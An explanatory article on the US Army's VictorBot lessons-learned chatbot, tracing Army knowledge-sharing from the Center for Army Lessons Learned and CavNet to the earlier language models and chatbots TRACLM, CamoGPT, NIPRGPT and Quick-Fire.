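# VictorBot, the US Army's chatbot for soldiers

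## What VictorBot is, and the terms needed to follow its story

Victor is a software platform that the United States Army is building to pool what its soldiers have learned in training and in war. It combines a discussion forum with a chatbot, VictorBot, which answers typed questions and cites the posts and reports behind its answers. The Combined Arms Command, an Army headquarters at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, runs the project. A soldier might ask VictorBot how to prepare for a training event. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026), a short summary of the WIRED article that made the project widely known, gives the example of asking how to set up electromagnetic warfare equipment for a particular mission. A first group of soldiers and Army civilians began testing Victor in August 2026. The Army planned to release it to the whole force that fall, but no public report of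 that release had appeared by early December.

The Army wants VictorBot because useful knowledge sits in many separate databases, where soldiers lose time searching for it or never find it. *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (U.S. Army, 2026) quotes Lt. Col. Jonathan Nielsen, who leads the project, complaining that soldiers have to "comb through a haystack of links." The Army plans to leave the existing databases in place, connect them, and give the soldier one written answer, preferably on a phone. The intended users range from a squad leader in the motor pool, where a unit keeps and repairs its vehicles, to a company commander in the field. The Army published these aims without figures on how often the answers are right.

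### The headquarters in charge

The Combined Arms Command oversees Army doctrine, training, education and leader development. It was called the Combined Arms Center until 2 October 2025. Woode (2025) reported in *U.S. Army Combined Arms Center Redesignated as U.S. Army Combined Arms Command* that its mission and authorities stayed the same. Its new parent is the Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM, which the Army activated in Austin, Texas, on the day of the renaming, under a four-star general, David Hodne.

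The Army formed T2COM by merging its Training and Doctrine Command with Army Futures Command, which already had its headquarters in Austin, according to *Army Inactivates Training and Doctrine Command*, an article from the Association of the United States Army. *Transformation and Training Command activated* (Borgeson, 2025) lists three commands under T2COM: the Combined Arms Command, the Recruiting Command, and the Futures and Concepts Command. The people who run Victor therefore report to the same general as the Army's recruiters and the planners of its future forces.

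The Center for Army Lessons Learned, part of the Combined Arms Command, long collected the Army's lessons. By July 2026 the Army had shut the Center down as an organization and moved many of its staff and functions into a new office, the Transformation Integration Directorate, as Woode (2026) reported in *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate*. Its acting director, Paul Reese, said that one office could now spot a problem in an exercise or operation, work out what to change, make the change and later measure whether it had helped. Reese has also spoken publicly for the Victor project. The Army is building Victor as a new way to search its lessons just as it has reorganized the people who gather and edit them.

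### Lessons, reviews and doctrine

A *lesson learned* is an observation from training or combat that someone has recorded so that other units can act on it. For example, DefenseScoop (2026), in an article on the Army's new command network, reported that soldiers had worked out that laying a T-shirt soaked in iced water over certain antennas cooled them enough to function. This becomes a lesson learned once someone files it with a note on the heat and the type of antenna, so that a unit packing for the desert can use it.

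Soldiers often share observations like this in an *after-action review*, a structured discussion their unit holds after an exercise or operation about what happened and why. Suppose the soldiers with the hot antennas had lost contact with a neighboring platoon that afternoon. In the review, they would discuss what they had planned, when the link dropped and why, and a junior soldier might mention the T-shirt. If nobody writes up the discussion, or the write-up stays on one unit's shared drive, the next unit can't learn from it.

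*Doctrine* is the Army's official published guidance on how its forces operate. One example is the rule that a unit should plan several ways to communicate, so that one broken radio does not cut it off. Writing doctrine and getting it to soldiers takes time. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* describes plans to speed this up with an AI tool that would assist the writers, who would still write the manuals themselves.

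*Tactics, techniques and procedures*, which soldiers shorten to TTPs, are the more practical know-how. A tactic is a way of arranging and using forces in relation to each other, such as having one group watch a road while another crosses it. A technique is an optional method, such as the wet T-shirt. A procedure is a fixed series of steps, such as the radio check that every operator performs the same way before a vehicle leaves base.

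The Army wants Victor to combine all of this material, although some of it is much more authoritative than the rest. A manual has the Army's approval, while a forum post may be one sergeant's opinion, so a soldier who gets a single blended answer needs to know which of the two it rests on. Conflicts between them could also be useful to headquarters. Reese told a conference in August 2026 that Victor would take in both doctrine and observations and point out where a significant share of the force was not following the doctrine, which might lead the Army to rewrite it. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported the talk in *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026).

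### What "trained on" can mean

A *language model* is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve the predictions. The trained model retains these numbers but not the documents. It can often reproduce facts from the documents, but it has no dependable record of where any given fact came from.

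*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing language model on chosen material. An Army team could fine-tune a commercial model on thousands of after-action reviews so that its answers lean towards Army vocabulary and experience. If one of those reviews later proved wrong, the team could not simply remove it from the model. It would have to train the model again or correct it in some other way that might not last.

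In *retrieval*, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the soldier's question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The model itself doesn't change. Because the software selects the passages, it can list them as sources. The Army can add a report to the store in the morning and have it used in answers that afternoon, and once someone deletes a report, later searches won't find it.

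Journalists use "trained on" for both fine-tuning and retrieval, which makes it hard to tell which one VictorBot uses. Semafor wrote that the Army's model is trained on internal information from the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, reported that it was trained on more than 500 data sources. Taken literally, both describe fine-tuning or something like it. But Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Army Creates AI Chatbot to Support Frontline Decisions* describes an algorithm that "pulls from" more than 500 military repositories, which sounds like retrieval. The NDTV and Homeland Security Today accounts are second-hand and give the same figure, so they are probably paraphrases of one remark and should not count as separate evidence.

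Victor seems more likely to use retrieval than fine-tuning alone. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told WIRED, as quoted by IBTimes UK, that Victor can "generate a response and cite all of the lessons learned" from different units. Fine-tuning alone doesn't give a model a reliable way to do that. The Army's plans to connect existing databases also suggest retrieval, as does Reese's remark in August that his staff were starting to "ingest" more than 1,600 of them. Victor may also be fine-tuned, since a team can fine-tune a model and then connect it to a searchable store. The distinction matters because it affects whether soldiers and the Army can read the report behind an answer, and whether the Army can remove a mistaken report.

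### Electromagnetic warfare in outline

Electromagnetic warfare means detecting, disrupting and protecting the use of radio, radar and other signals. Armies rely on these signals to talk, navigate by satellite, steer drones and spot aircraft. Each side listens for the enemy's transmissions, which can reveal where the enemy's units are, and may try to jam them. It also has to keep its own links working. Miller called electromagnetic warfare "such a hard topic" when explaining Victor to WIRED. It is hard because the right way to set up the equipment changes with the circumstances.

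The first factor is location. Radio waves weaken with distance, and hills, buildings and trees block or scatter them. A setup that works on an open plain may work poorly in a valley town, where walls obstruct the signal and civilian phones and routers crowd the same frequencies. Heat can matter too, as the soldiers with the iced T-shirt found.

The unit's goal also matters. Soldiers who want to stay hidden will transmit as little as they can. Soldiers guarding a supply depot against drones may accept that an enemy can detect them if they can break the link between a drone and its pilot. A unit that jams carelessly can also silence its own side's radios.

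Opponents also adapt. A drone that trails a thin optical fiber back to its operator has no radio control link, so a defense that relies on jamming one will fail against it however well the crew has set it up. The Center for Army Lessons Learned published a paper in August 2025 whose title calls such drones a significant challenge. The Army's own equipment keeps changing too. A photograph in Nofziger (2025), in *Year in Review*, shows soldiers' kit from the July 2025 counter-drone exercise in Europe, including a device named the Spectrum Situational Awareness System.

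Electromagnetic warfare questions are therefore hard for VictorBot, because a report that is accurate about one brigade in one valley can mislead a soldier working in different conditions. Reese proposes that each soldier build a profile on a phone, so that the system can offer techniques suited to the soldier's theater and update them after a transfer. That would help with place, terrain and climate, but a profile based on location would not account for changes in the mission or the enemy's habits during a single posting.

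### Iran and Ukraine as sources of lessons

Operation Epic Fury was the American military campaign against Iran, fought alongside Israel. It began on 28 February 2026, and combat lasted 38 days, until a ceasefire on the night of 7 April. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's current name for itself) *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) lists the campaign's goals as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and ensuring that Iran never has nuclear weapons.

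The operation's formal end is harder to date. On 1 May, President Trump notified Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", as Axios reported in *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). The date mattered legally because the War Powers Act requires a president to seek congressional approval for hostilities that last longer than 60 days. Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared the operation concluded on 5 May, and Bloomberg Government's *US Says Offensive Phase of Iran War Over* (2026) noted that another cargo ship had come under attack in the Strait of Hormuz. The wider conflict continued, and the ceasefire collapsed in July.

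Most of the published results concern strikes from the air and losses at sea, but the Army also took part. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Patriot and THAAD missile defenses, HIMARS rocket launchers and counter-drone systems among the equipment in use. Army crews operate Patriot and THAAD, and the Army is one of the services that fire HIMARS. Its crews would have come home with plenty to report. But WIRED's article appeared on 8 April, the day after the fighting paused, so any Iran material in Victor by then was less than six weeks old. Units can hardly have had time to hold their reviews, let alone find out whether a fix that worked once would work again.

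The United States is not fighting in Ukraine, so its Army has to learn from other people's experience there. The Center for Army Lessons Learned described several ways to get this knowledge, including talks between the staffs of allied armies and other contacts between militaries. Its analysts turned what they gathered into publications, and a web database, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, served as the central archive. The Center's catalog includes a February 2024 study of how Ukraine's Territorial Defense Forces kept their command posts from being destroyed, a March 2026 paper on supplying energy to the front, and a guide to how Russia fights, from the intelligence staff of the former Training and Doctrine Command. The Army collects lessons from other wars in the same way. The catalog has Israeli lessons on fighting underground in Gaza, and AFCEA's account of Victor also mentions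 Lebanon.

Such reports describe recent experience of a long war against Russian forces, and the American Army has little such experience of its own. They are also less direct than a sergeant's note about an antenna, because they pass from the Ukrainian soldiers who were there to an American analyst and then an editor. An American battalion that copies a Ukrainian command post will have different radios, generators and trucks, so somebody still has to work out which parts of the advice apply.

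## How soldiers shared lessons before chatbots, 1985 to 2022

Since 1985 the Army has paid people to collect, edit and distribute soldiers' observations. In 2000 two officers took a simpler approach and gave company commanders a website where they could write to each other. Victor combines the two approaches, both of which had long records of successes and failures before the Army considered adding a chatbot.

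### The Center for Army Lessons Learned

During the Second World War the Army printed tips from soldiers in cheap booklets called *The Mailing List*. *Battle Lessons*, Baum's January 2005 New Yorker article, calls them imprecise and slow to arrive, and says that little improved over the next forty years. Nineteen service members died in the invasion of Grenada in October 1983. Some troops found their way with tourist maps, and communications were so poor that soldiers resorted to pay phones.

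The Army was also wasting a newer source of lessons, the National Training Center at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert, where units fight realistic mock battles while observers and instruments record what they do. The *History of the Army's Lessons Learned System* reports that, despite the center's huge cost, the Army had no method for capturing what units learned there.

Gen. John Wickham, the Army's chief of staff, founded the Center for Army Lessons Learned on 1 August 1985, according to U.S. Army (2015). At first, its staff asked the trainers at Fort Irwin which mistakes units kept making and published the answers in four bulletins a year. By Baum's account, readers filed the bulletins away and largely forgot them. The Center first collected lessons from combat in 1989, during the American invasion of Panama.

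By early 2005 it had five liaison officers with units in Iraq and two in Afghanistan, and officers in the field were sending it after-action reviews every day. At Fort Leavenworth thirty analysts, all retired from the military, read the reviews, looked for trends and reconciled the lessons with doctrine. They published the results on a website open only to the military, Defense Department civilians and coalition allies, and in binders, pocket booklets and plastic cards. When Baum asked the director, Col. Larry Saul, what the Army had learned in Iraq, Saul replied "Not much", because he considered a lesson learned only once soldiers behaved differently.

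### From a casualty pattern to a handbook

The Center created its *First 100 Days* handbooks because units in Iraq suffered slightly but clearly more casualties early in a deployment, mostly in the first hundred days. Col. Steven Mains, Saul's successor, said this pattern led his staff to ask what soldiers knew on day 250 that they had needed to know at the start (Selby, 2008, *New Army Handbooks Focus on First 100 Days of Combat*).

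The Center questioned more than 1,700 soldiers, from the junior ranks up to captains. About 1,000 of the responses came from interviews with units in Kuwait that were leaving the war and with soldiers at three bases in the United States, according to the U.S. Army's *New Handbook Helps Soldiers Survive First 100 Days in Iraq*. The staff turned the answers into advice, such as warnings about complacency and about an enemy who watched American habits and adapted to them. A separate edition for leaders followed the same method, and the U.S. Army's *Leader Handbook Looks at First 100 Days in Combat* announced it in August 2007.

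The soldiers' handbook was the most requested publication from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, according to *Second Half Prologue*, a This American Life radio segment. But demand for the booklet doesn't show that it saved lives, and the leaders' edition came out more than four years after the invasion of Iraq. The Center later reused the title for guides to the first months in a new job, including one for company leaders that it lists in its 2022 series.

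### The 1995 audit

*Military Training* (1995), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined whether lessons like these made any difference. GAO, which audits the government for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, spent a year reviewing the lessons programs of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Joint Staff, which works across the four services. Auditors checked whether each program collected the important lessons, analyzed them for recurring weaknesses, got them to the people who needed them and made sure the fixes worked. They read reports in the databases and interviewed program managers, training center officials and unit leaders. For the Army, they relied mainly on an audit GAO had finished in 1993.

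Units repeated many of the same mistakes in the early 1990s. In 1993 Marine Corps evaluators reported that an attempt to break through an obstacle had failed, partly because the engineers and the attacking units had coordinated poorly. In 1994 they reported that poor coordination had helped send a breaching force forward before its supporting force was in place. The services had trouble transmitting air tasking orders, which tell aircraft what missions to fly, in the Gulf War and again in Haiti in 1994. After the intervention in Somalia, Air Force staff wrote that "we end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results" and that earlier reports had already documented almost every problem there.

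Some lessons never reached a database. The Marine Corps program received only about half of the after-action reports that units were supposed to send. One Air Force command had more than 4,000 lessons in its database but received only about one request a week from its units in 1994. Marines and sailors told GAO that they hadn't been trained to search the collections, which their services distributed on CD-ROM. Navy staff also said they were too busy to go through thousands of reports that weren't ranked by importance. The Navy's system rejected any new lesson that resembled one already on file, which prevented duplicates but also removed evidence that a problem was recurring. Commanders seldom used later exercises to test whether old problems had been fixed.

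The Army was the only service that routinely looked for trends. It studied friendly-fire incidents at Fort Irwin from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them, and the number fell by more than half. The auditors called this an excellent use of lessons. However, they date the fall from the plan in one passage and from 1990 in another, so some of it may have come before the plan.

Army units repeated mistakes too. In 1992 the Center listed poorly coordinated fire, reconnaissance and communications among persistent problems, many of which remained in 1995. When the Gulf War began, Army officials tried to fix weaknesses in training that could lead soldiers to fire on their own side. GAO's *Army Training*, the 1993 audit, found that the Army had known about most of them for two years. Army schools told the auditors that they used lessons to update courses and doctrine, but they kept no record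 of the changes, so nobody could trace which lessons had made a difference.

### One database for everyone

In 1979, GAO recommended a single database, open to the whole military. According to *Lessons about Lessons* (Thomas and Schultz, 2015), the military still lacked a good one in 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, the defense secretary asked what American forces had already learned about combating terrorism. Staff searched the existing joint database, asked the rest of the military for more, and took about three months to produce an answer, which officials considered inadequate.

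In April 2006, the Joint Staff picked a Marine Corps program as the starting point for a common system. The resulting Joint Lessons Learned Information System became the Defense Department's official store of lessons in January 2008. By then the department had more than 30 other systems, and their owners were slow to give them up. In August 2008, only about half of the organizations with the new system installed were using it.

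Users of the new system enter observations and label each one with a topic, such as "sustainment", so that others can find it. Staff can also use the system to send a problem to the office responsible for solving it and to track its progress. By March 2014 the system had more than 111,000 active users and held over 295,000 observations and about 135,000 documents. It ran on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, and on one that the United States shares with its closest allies.

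With that much material, search became the weak point. In August 2010 the Center's director, Col. Thomas Murphy, promised that soldiers would have veterans' lessons "at their fingertips" far faster that fall (Bower, 2010, *Center for Army Lessons Learned celebrates 25 years*). Five years later Thomas and Schultz still considered search one of the system's unsolved problems, although they expected IBM text-analysis software to help somewhat.

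GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) examined how the system handled lessons about using contractors in military operations. The Joint Staff office in charge of the database said that regular users, such as doctrine writers, knew how to find what they needed, but that occasional users struggled. The database had no label for contractor support. Officials at U.S. Central Command, which oversaw the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, shared these lessons only through personal contacts, e-mails and phone calls. Other headquarters kept them on local web pages. Commands had to enter important issues within 45 days of an exercise, but an official at U.S. European Command said its internal process could take a year or more.

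The Army was the only service generally collecting lessons on contractors, and it had built a page for them in its part of the system. Two of its regional headquarters, however, still kept lessons on local sites. In 2018 GAO found that people in the Marine Corps were phoning colleagues in the Air Force and Navy to pass on lessons about the F-35 fighter, according to Washington Technology's *What the F-35 can teach us about not sharing lessons learned* (2018).

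These later audits were much narrower than the 1995 one, so they can't show whether units now repeat fewer mistakes. They suggest that people still relied on knowing whom to call, even with a common database. Better search would have solved only part of the problem because military organizations are often reluctant to share their failures with outsiders, as Thomas and Schultz point out. Lt. Col. Nielsen was still complaining about repeated mistakes when he explained the need for Victor in 2026.

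### CompanyCommand

In the late 1990s Nate Allen and Tony Burgess each commanded a company, a unit of 100 to 200 soldiers, in the same brigade in Hawaii. They were next-door neighbors and spent many evenings on Allen's front porch, comparing notes on their sergeants and their soldiers' families. Allen told Baum that to share a good idea with Burgess through official channels, he would have had to send it two levels up for approval.

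In March 2000 they used their own savings to launch CompanyCommand.com, a public website where captains could ask each other questions. They took the format from a site where hunters and fishermen traded tips. They didn't ask the Army for permission, and they trusted captains not to post secrets, although the Army normally vetted every posting. A lieutenant colonel phoned one of the site's operators and advised the group to get a lawyer. A year later the group opened PlatoonLeader.org for lieutenants, who lead platoons of about 30 soldiers.

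The Army adopted the sites instead of closing them. It began providing server space and support in 2002, and later made them part of a larger group of forums, the Battle Command Knowledge System, according to Nextgov's *Army lessons learned* (2006). The group also included LogNet, a forum for soldiers in supply, transport and maintenance. An Army Reserve major in Wisconsin wanted to train logistics units for Iraq, but learned that the Army had no written doctrine or useful teaching material on the subject. He asked on LogNet, and the replies led him to a major in Texas who had set up a logistics base in Iraq.

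### CavNet and the rigged posters

Maj. Patrick Michaelis, who had run PlatoonLeader, built a wartime version called CavNet for the 1st Cavalry Division in Baghdad. It opened on 4 April 2004 on the military's secret network, mainly for the division's 220 company commanders. He told Frontline in a February 2005 interview, *innovating and improvising*, that a commander had to be able to log on, read, post and leave within about ten minutes, or the site would be useless.

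Every headquarters could already see in the Army's systems that a unit had found a bomb at a certain spot. Michaelis wanted CavNet to show how the unit had found it. In one example he gave, soldiers raided a house and found that the man they wanted was out. They left three soldiers inside and drove the vehicles out of sight. The man came home 25 minutes later, and they detained him. An ordinary report would have recorded the detention but not the tactic, which other units could copy.

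One CavNet post probably prevented casualties. A leader reported a bomb hidden behind a poster of Moqtada al-Sadr, a radical Shiite cleric. Across the city, a commander whose unit had to take down posters read the report and briefed his leaders before a patrol. One of them spotted a matching poster and, instead of ripping it down, called the bomb disposal team, which found it was rigged to explode.

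The story comes from Michaelis, who had strong reason to favor it. Nextgov printed another version from the head of the company that built the Battle Command Knowledge System. He said a soldier used that system to report his suspicions about an odd-looking poster, and specialists confirmed them before the Army alerted other units. Michaelis's version is better evidence because he told it earlier and was serving with the division in Baghdad.

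He also admitted that he had wrongly assumed company commanders could easily get onto the secret network. In August 2004 only about 2 percent of companies had a direct connection at their command posts, and by the time of the interview about half did. Where every company was connected, he said, more than 85 percent used CavNet daily and two-thirds of battalions were putting its posts into their daily orders.

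### Why the Army kept both

The forums were faster because a CavNet post appeared as soon as its author sent it. Officers could e-mail the Center a question and usually got a reply within a day, but most of those who spoke to Baum said its information often seemed stale, or irrelevant once analysts had fitted it to doctrine. Official channels could move quickly against a single urgent threat. When insurgents began driving car bombs among the vehicles in moving convoys, a Pentagon task force on homemade bombs worked out countermeasures and got them into training within 24 hours of writing them up. That task force had about eighty people working on one kind of weapon, while the Center's thirty analysts covered everything from field kitchens to mortar attacks.

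The Center's slower process gave its analysts time to compare one unit's report with many others and with doctrine before recommending anything. On PlatoonLeader, Michaelis had let doubtful posts stand because he knew other members would correct them. He thought this too risky in combat, where a commander might copy a tactic that broke the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may use force. Military lawyers therefore read every CavNet post. They could tell a commander whether a tactic was allowed, but he had to judge for himself whether it would work in his area.

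The need for secrecy limited what soldiers could share and who could read it. CompanyCommand began on the open internet, where a captain anywhere could join but nobody could safely describe current tactics. People writing on CavNet could be specific about the enemy, but only those with access to the secret network could read what they wrote, and the site loaded slowly over the connection from the United States. The Center could publish a pocket handbook for units that had not yet left home and put its most sensitive material on the secret network.

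The forums also depended on who happened to be using them. GAO had warned in 1995 that informal sharing fails when the military moves people to new assignments. Michaelis saw the same thing when company leaders finished their commands with a CD full of useful material that no one passed on. Soldiers could use a forum to warn the next patrol about a poster, but it took the Center to question 1,700 soldiers about their first hundred days, and only the Army's schools and headquarters could change what every recruit learned.

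Michaelis tried to connect the two by inviting doctrine writers, instructors and training center staff to Baghdad for 30 to 45 days. Each would go on roughly 25 to 40 patrols, encourage commanders to post on CavNet, and take what they had learned back to their own organizations. He kept the visits short so that they would not lose touch with the institutions they were supposed to change. In February 2005 he was still working with the Training and Doctrine Command to firmly establish the program.

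## The Army's first chatbots and language models, 2023 to 2025

In April 2026 WIRED described Victor as a rare case of the military building AI for itself. By then Army researchers had fine-tuned three language models, and the Army and the Air Force had each given their staff a chatbot. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also had a tool called Quick-Fire, which used soldiers' reports to answer typed questions and linked to the documents it cited. The Army wants VictorBot to do much the same. WIRED's description fits better if building AI means training a model, because companies had trained the models behind both services' chatbots.

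### A model trained on Army publications

In October 2022 analysts at the Army's Research and Analysis Center, or TRAC, were using a small language model called T0 to summarize documents during a large technology experiment. T0 was an open model, meaning anyone could download it, so the analysts could run it on classified networks. It often worked well but had trouble with Army jargon and descriptions of Army equipment. TRAC therefore tried fine-tuning open models on Army text, as Ruiz and Sell describe in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024). TRAC named the resulting models TRACLM.

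The team downloaded about 4,300 unclassified documents, roughly 60 million words, from the Army's publishing website. Doctrine manuals, from the short core publications to the detailed ones on techniques, made up about 27 percent of the text, regulations 20 percent, and technical manuals 15 percent. None of the categories that Ruiz and Sell list covers after-action reviews or soldiers' observations, so the experiment can't show how well a model would learn the kind of lessons the Army wants to put in Victor.

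TRAC built three versions. The first learned only to continue Army text and couldn't reliably follow instructions. For the second, TRAC switched to a larger model from Meta and added about 52,000 general questions with answers. This produced a usable chatbot, but it struggled with follow-up questions. For the third, TRAC started from a model by the French company Mistral and used a bigger Mistral model to turn the Army documents into about 500,000 questions and answers. The bigger model wrote a question and answer from each chunk of text, graded them, and tried again up to ten times if they were poor. TRAC mixed the results with about 300,000 general examples. Training took 26 hours on one workstation, or about three days including the time to generate the questions.

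To measure the results, TRAC built MilBench, a set of multiple-choice tests. One had 577 questions from West Point courses and the Army's staff college for mid-career officers. The other four had 10,000 items each and tested a model's grasp of military prose, for example by having it fill in a missing word or decide whether one sentence followed another. TRAC also ran two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of truthfulness. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for TRACLM and three general models.

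| Model | Army exam questions | Missing word | Next sentence | General knowledge | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, third version | 69.9 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.8 | 66.2 | 75.1 | 52.0 | 62.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.3 | 76.6 | 57.9 | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.9 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 66.6 | 63.1 |

TRACLM had the best average, but the comparison with Mistral 7B is more informative because the two started from the same model. TRACLM scored nine points higher than Mistral 7B on both the Army exam questions and general knowledge. Army manuals are unlikely to explain the gain in general knowledge, so much of TRACLM's improvement may have come from the 300,000 general examples.

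Meta's Llama 3, a general model of similar size, beat TRACLM on the exam by about 17 questions out of 577. A gap that small could be due to chance, but a free model with no special Army training still did about as well as TRACLM. The exam was also imperfect, because TRAC took some of the questions from online study guides that any of these models might have seen in training.

TRACLM learned military vocabulary. When the researchers asked about Class III and Class V supplies, it correctly identified them as fuel and ammunition, while Zephyr, a general model, misidentified them as consumables and repair parts. But TRACLM could handle only about 3,000 words at a time, and its answers contained more fabrications as it neared that limit. Its answers also sometimes named OpenAI as its maker. Ruiz and Sell urged "extreme caution" before anyone built it into Army systems. They had not yet tested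 how well models answer from documents supplied with the question, which is closer to VictorBot's task.

All of these models are long out of date, but developers are still adapting models for military use. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a military model that can run on a local device without a network connection, and reports that it equals OpenAI's GPT-5 on military tasks. Its developers prepared their own training data and tests, so an outside comparison would be stronger evidence. *SALUTE* (2026), by Park, In and colleagues at two South Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems, draws on ten years of defense news as well as doctrine, so its test covers recent military events that a model trained only on manuals would miss.

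A model that knows the Army's vocabulary can still give answers that break the Army's rules. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) gave 21 commercial models 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. They recorded wrong answers and refusals, and found what they called critical gaps in the models' safety for military work. Most earlier safety tests had covered general social risks, so a model could pass them and still give a soldier unlawful advice.

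### CamoGPT and NIPRGPT

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began work on the chatbot CamoGPT in the fall of 2023 and released it in the spring of 2024. It had 75,000 users by August 2025, according to Comanse's Army magazine article *Army Intelligence* (2025). Comanse does not say whether all of them used it regularly. In January 2026, DefenseScoop reported daily use in the thousands in *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026).

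Only eight people worked on CamoGPT, three of them soldiers and five contractors. One of the soldiers, the data engineer Aidan Doyle, told Comanse that "our team does not train LLMs" (large language models). The team hosted open models from Meta, Google and Mistral, and users could get answers that drew on Army doctrine and training materials. CamoGPT ran on the military's unclassified and secret networks but had no internet access. Doyle wanted the team to put more effort into an Army-specific model, which he expected to handle acronyms and doctrine much better. TRACLM's exam results suggest that the improvement might have been smaller than he expected.

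The Center for Army Lessons Learned recommended CamoGPT in an April 2025 handbook, *Commander and Staff Guide to Data Literacy*. In it, Hillner described CamoGPT as a platform for optimizing maintenance, logistics and supply, though Doyle's team was running it as a general chatbot. Hillner told readers never to trust its answers blindly and to have an expert check them. But one of his sample prompts was a request for help identifying high-value targets for a division, a task in which a mistake could kill people.

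In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory released its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, named after NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. The laboratory worked with companies to combine commercial AI tools into one service, and more than 700,000 people across the Defense Department used it, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The Air Force called it an experimental bridge and had always planned to close it, originally in 2026.

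NIPRGPT closed sooner because the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its website for commercial chatbots, on 9 December 2025. The Air Force gave NIPRGPT's users three weeks to move, but it provided no tool for exporting their work, and their files did not transfer automatically. ExecutiveGov later confirmed that NIPRGPT had shut down on 31 December. The Air Force told staff to save anything important in official records, where finished memos and slides should already have been. Victor's users could face a similar problem if the Army ever closed it, because a soldier's forum post might exist nowhere else.

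GenAI.mil also absorbed GAMECHANGER, an older government search engine that used AI to support searches of more than 50,000 defense policy documents. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office (CDAO) was closing GAMECHANGER and moving its data into GenAI.mil.

The Army kept CamoGPT but had turned it back into a research tool by January 2026. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it was now useful for testing AI agents, software that carries out tasks in several steps. The Army has not published what it spent on CamoGPT, and the Air Force has not published what it spent on NIPRGPT.

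### Buying instead of building

For everyday use, the Army replaced CamoGPT with a commercial product, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which it launched in May 2025 and which Ask Sage runs. The contract is worth up to $49 million over five years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an announcement credited in its headline to the platform itself. Users could choose among models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and others, and by January 2026 there were more than 23 models. The Workspace ran in the Army's own cloud and could handle controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but must be protected by the government under law or policy. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that the Army also planned to extend the Workspace to the secret network.

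About 19,000 people signed up in less than 45 days. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* said a free 30-day trial may have helped attract these early users. After the trial, users had to ask their organization for a token to buy a subscription. In June 2025 Ask Sage won another $10 million, for one year, to offer the Workspace to the Joint Staff, the defense secretary's office and the military's regional and specialist commands.

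Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, argued that the Army should stop trying to copy commercial products. "Everybody was doing a science project," he complained. He was talking about office work, and he and other officials often treated targeting and battle planning separately. Victor falls between the two. Searching documents is a common commercial task, but the Army's reports and the judgment needed to rank them are specific to the Army.

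Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief who founded Ask Sage, said the company reduced errors by having several models check one another's answers and by adding checks in ordinary code. Cross-checking can catch a mistake that only one model makes, but it would help less if all the models worked from the same outdated manual.

In SIGNAL Media's *Army's New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* (2025), Garciga gave two examples of time saved. The Army needed to update 30,000 job descriptions, which he estimated would have taken 45 people 30 days. Three people did it with the Workspace in less than two weeks. Officials also cut the initial review of a new Army regulation from as much as 120 days to an average of 35. These savings are large even if the original estimates were too high, but Garciga did not say how many job descriptions needed correcting afterward.

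He also described how several commands kept asking for the same contract data, a problem that better models would not solve. The Army had the office that owned the data prepare one set for everyone. The Army was trying to identify an owner for each widely used set of data, partly because storing many copies is expensive. The Victor team faces the same task with far more databases, and with old reports whose authors may have left the Army.

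### Quick-Fire

Quick-Fire was the closest predecessor to VictorBot. The Center for Army Lessons Learned developed it as a portal for submitting observations. In July 2024, the Center published a video showing soldiers how to submit them, *Quick-Fire Navigation, a Step-by-Step Tutorial (using a desktop browser)* (Hagen, 2024). The Center first stored the observations in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and later moved them to Army Vantage, a data platform that runs on Palantir software. The move made the AI functions possible.

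The fullest public account is *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024). The Army's website dates it 19 January 2024, but the article describes what Quick-Fire could do between April and June 2025 and treats early 2026 as the future, so the Army must have rewritten it after January 2024. Relying on the website's date would place the AI functions more than a year too early.

By mid-2025 a soldier could ask Quick-Fire a question in ordinary language. It used generative AI to write an answer from observations, doctrine and other documents, with citations linked to the documents. It could also search videos and summarize them in sections, like YouTube chapters. Dashboards sorted the observations by subject, such as training or equipment, so staff could see where problems clustered. Users could upload their own field reports.

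Quick-Fire could also draft after-action reviews. This might save a staff officer an evening of typing, but a draft could easily leave out a junior soldier's remark about a wet T-shirt. If units filed these drafts without checking them, Quick-Fire could later cite a model's mistakes as soldiers' experience.

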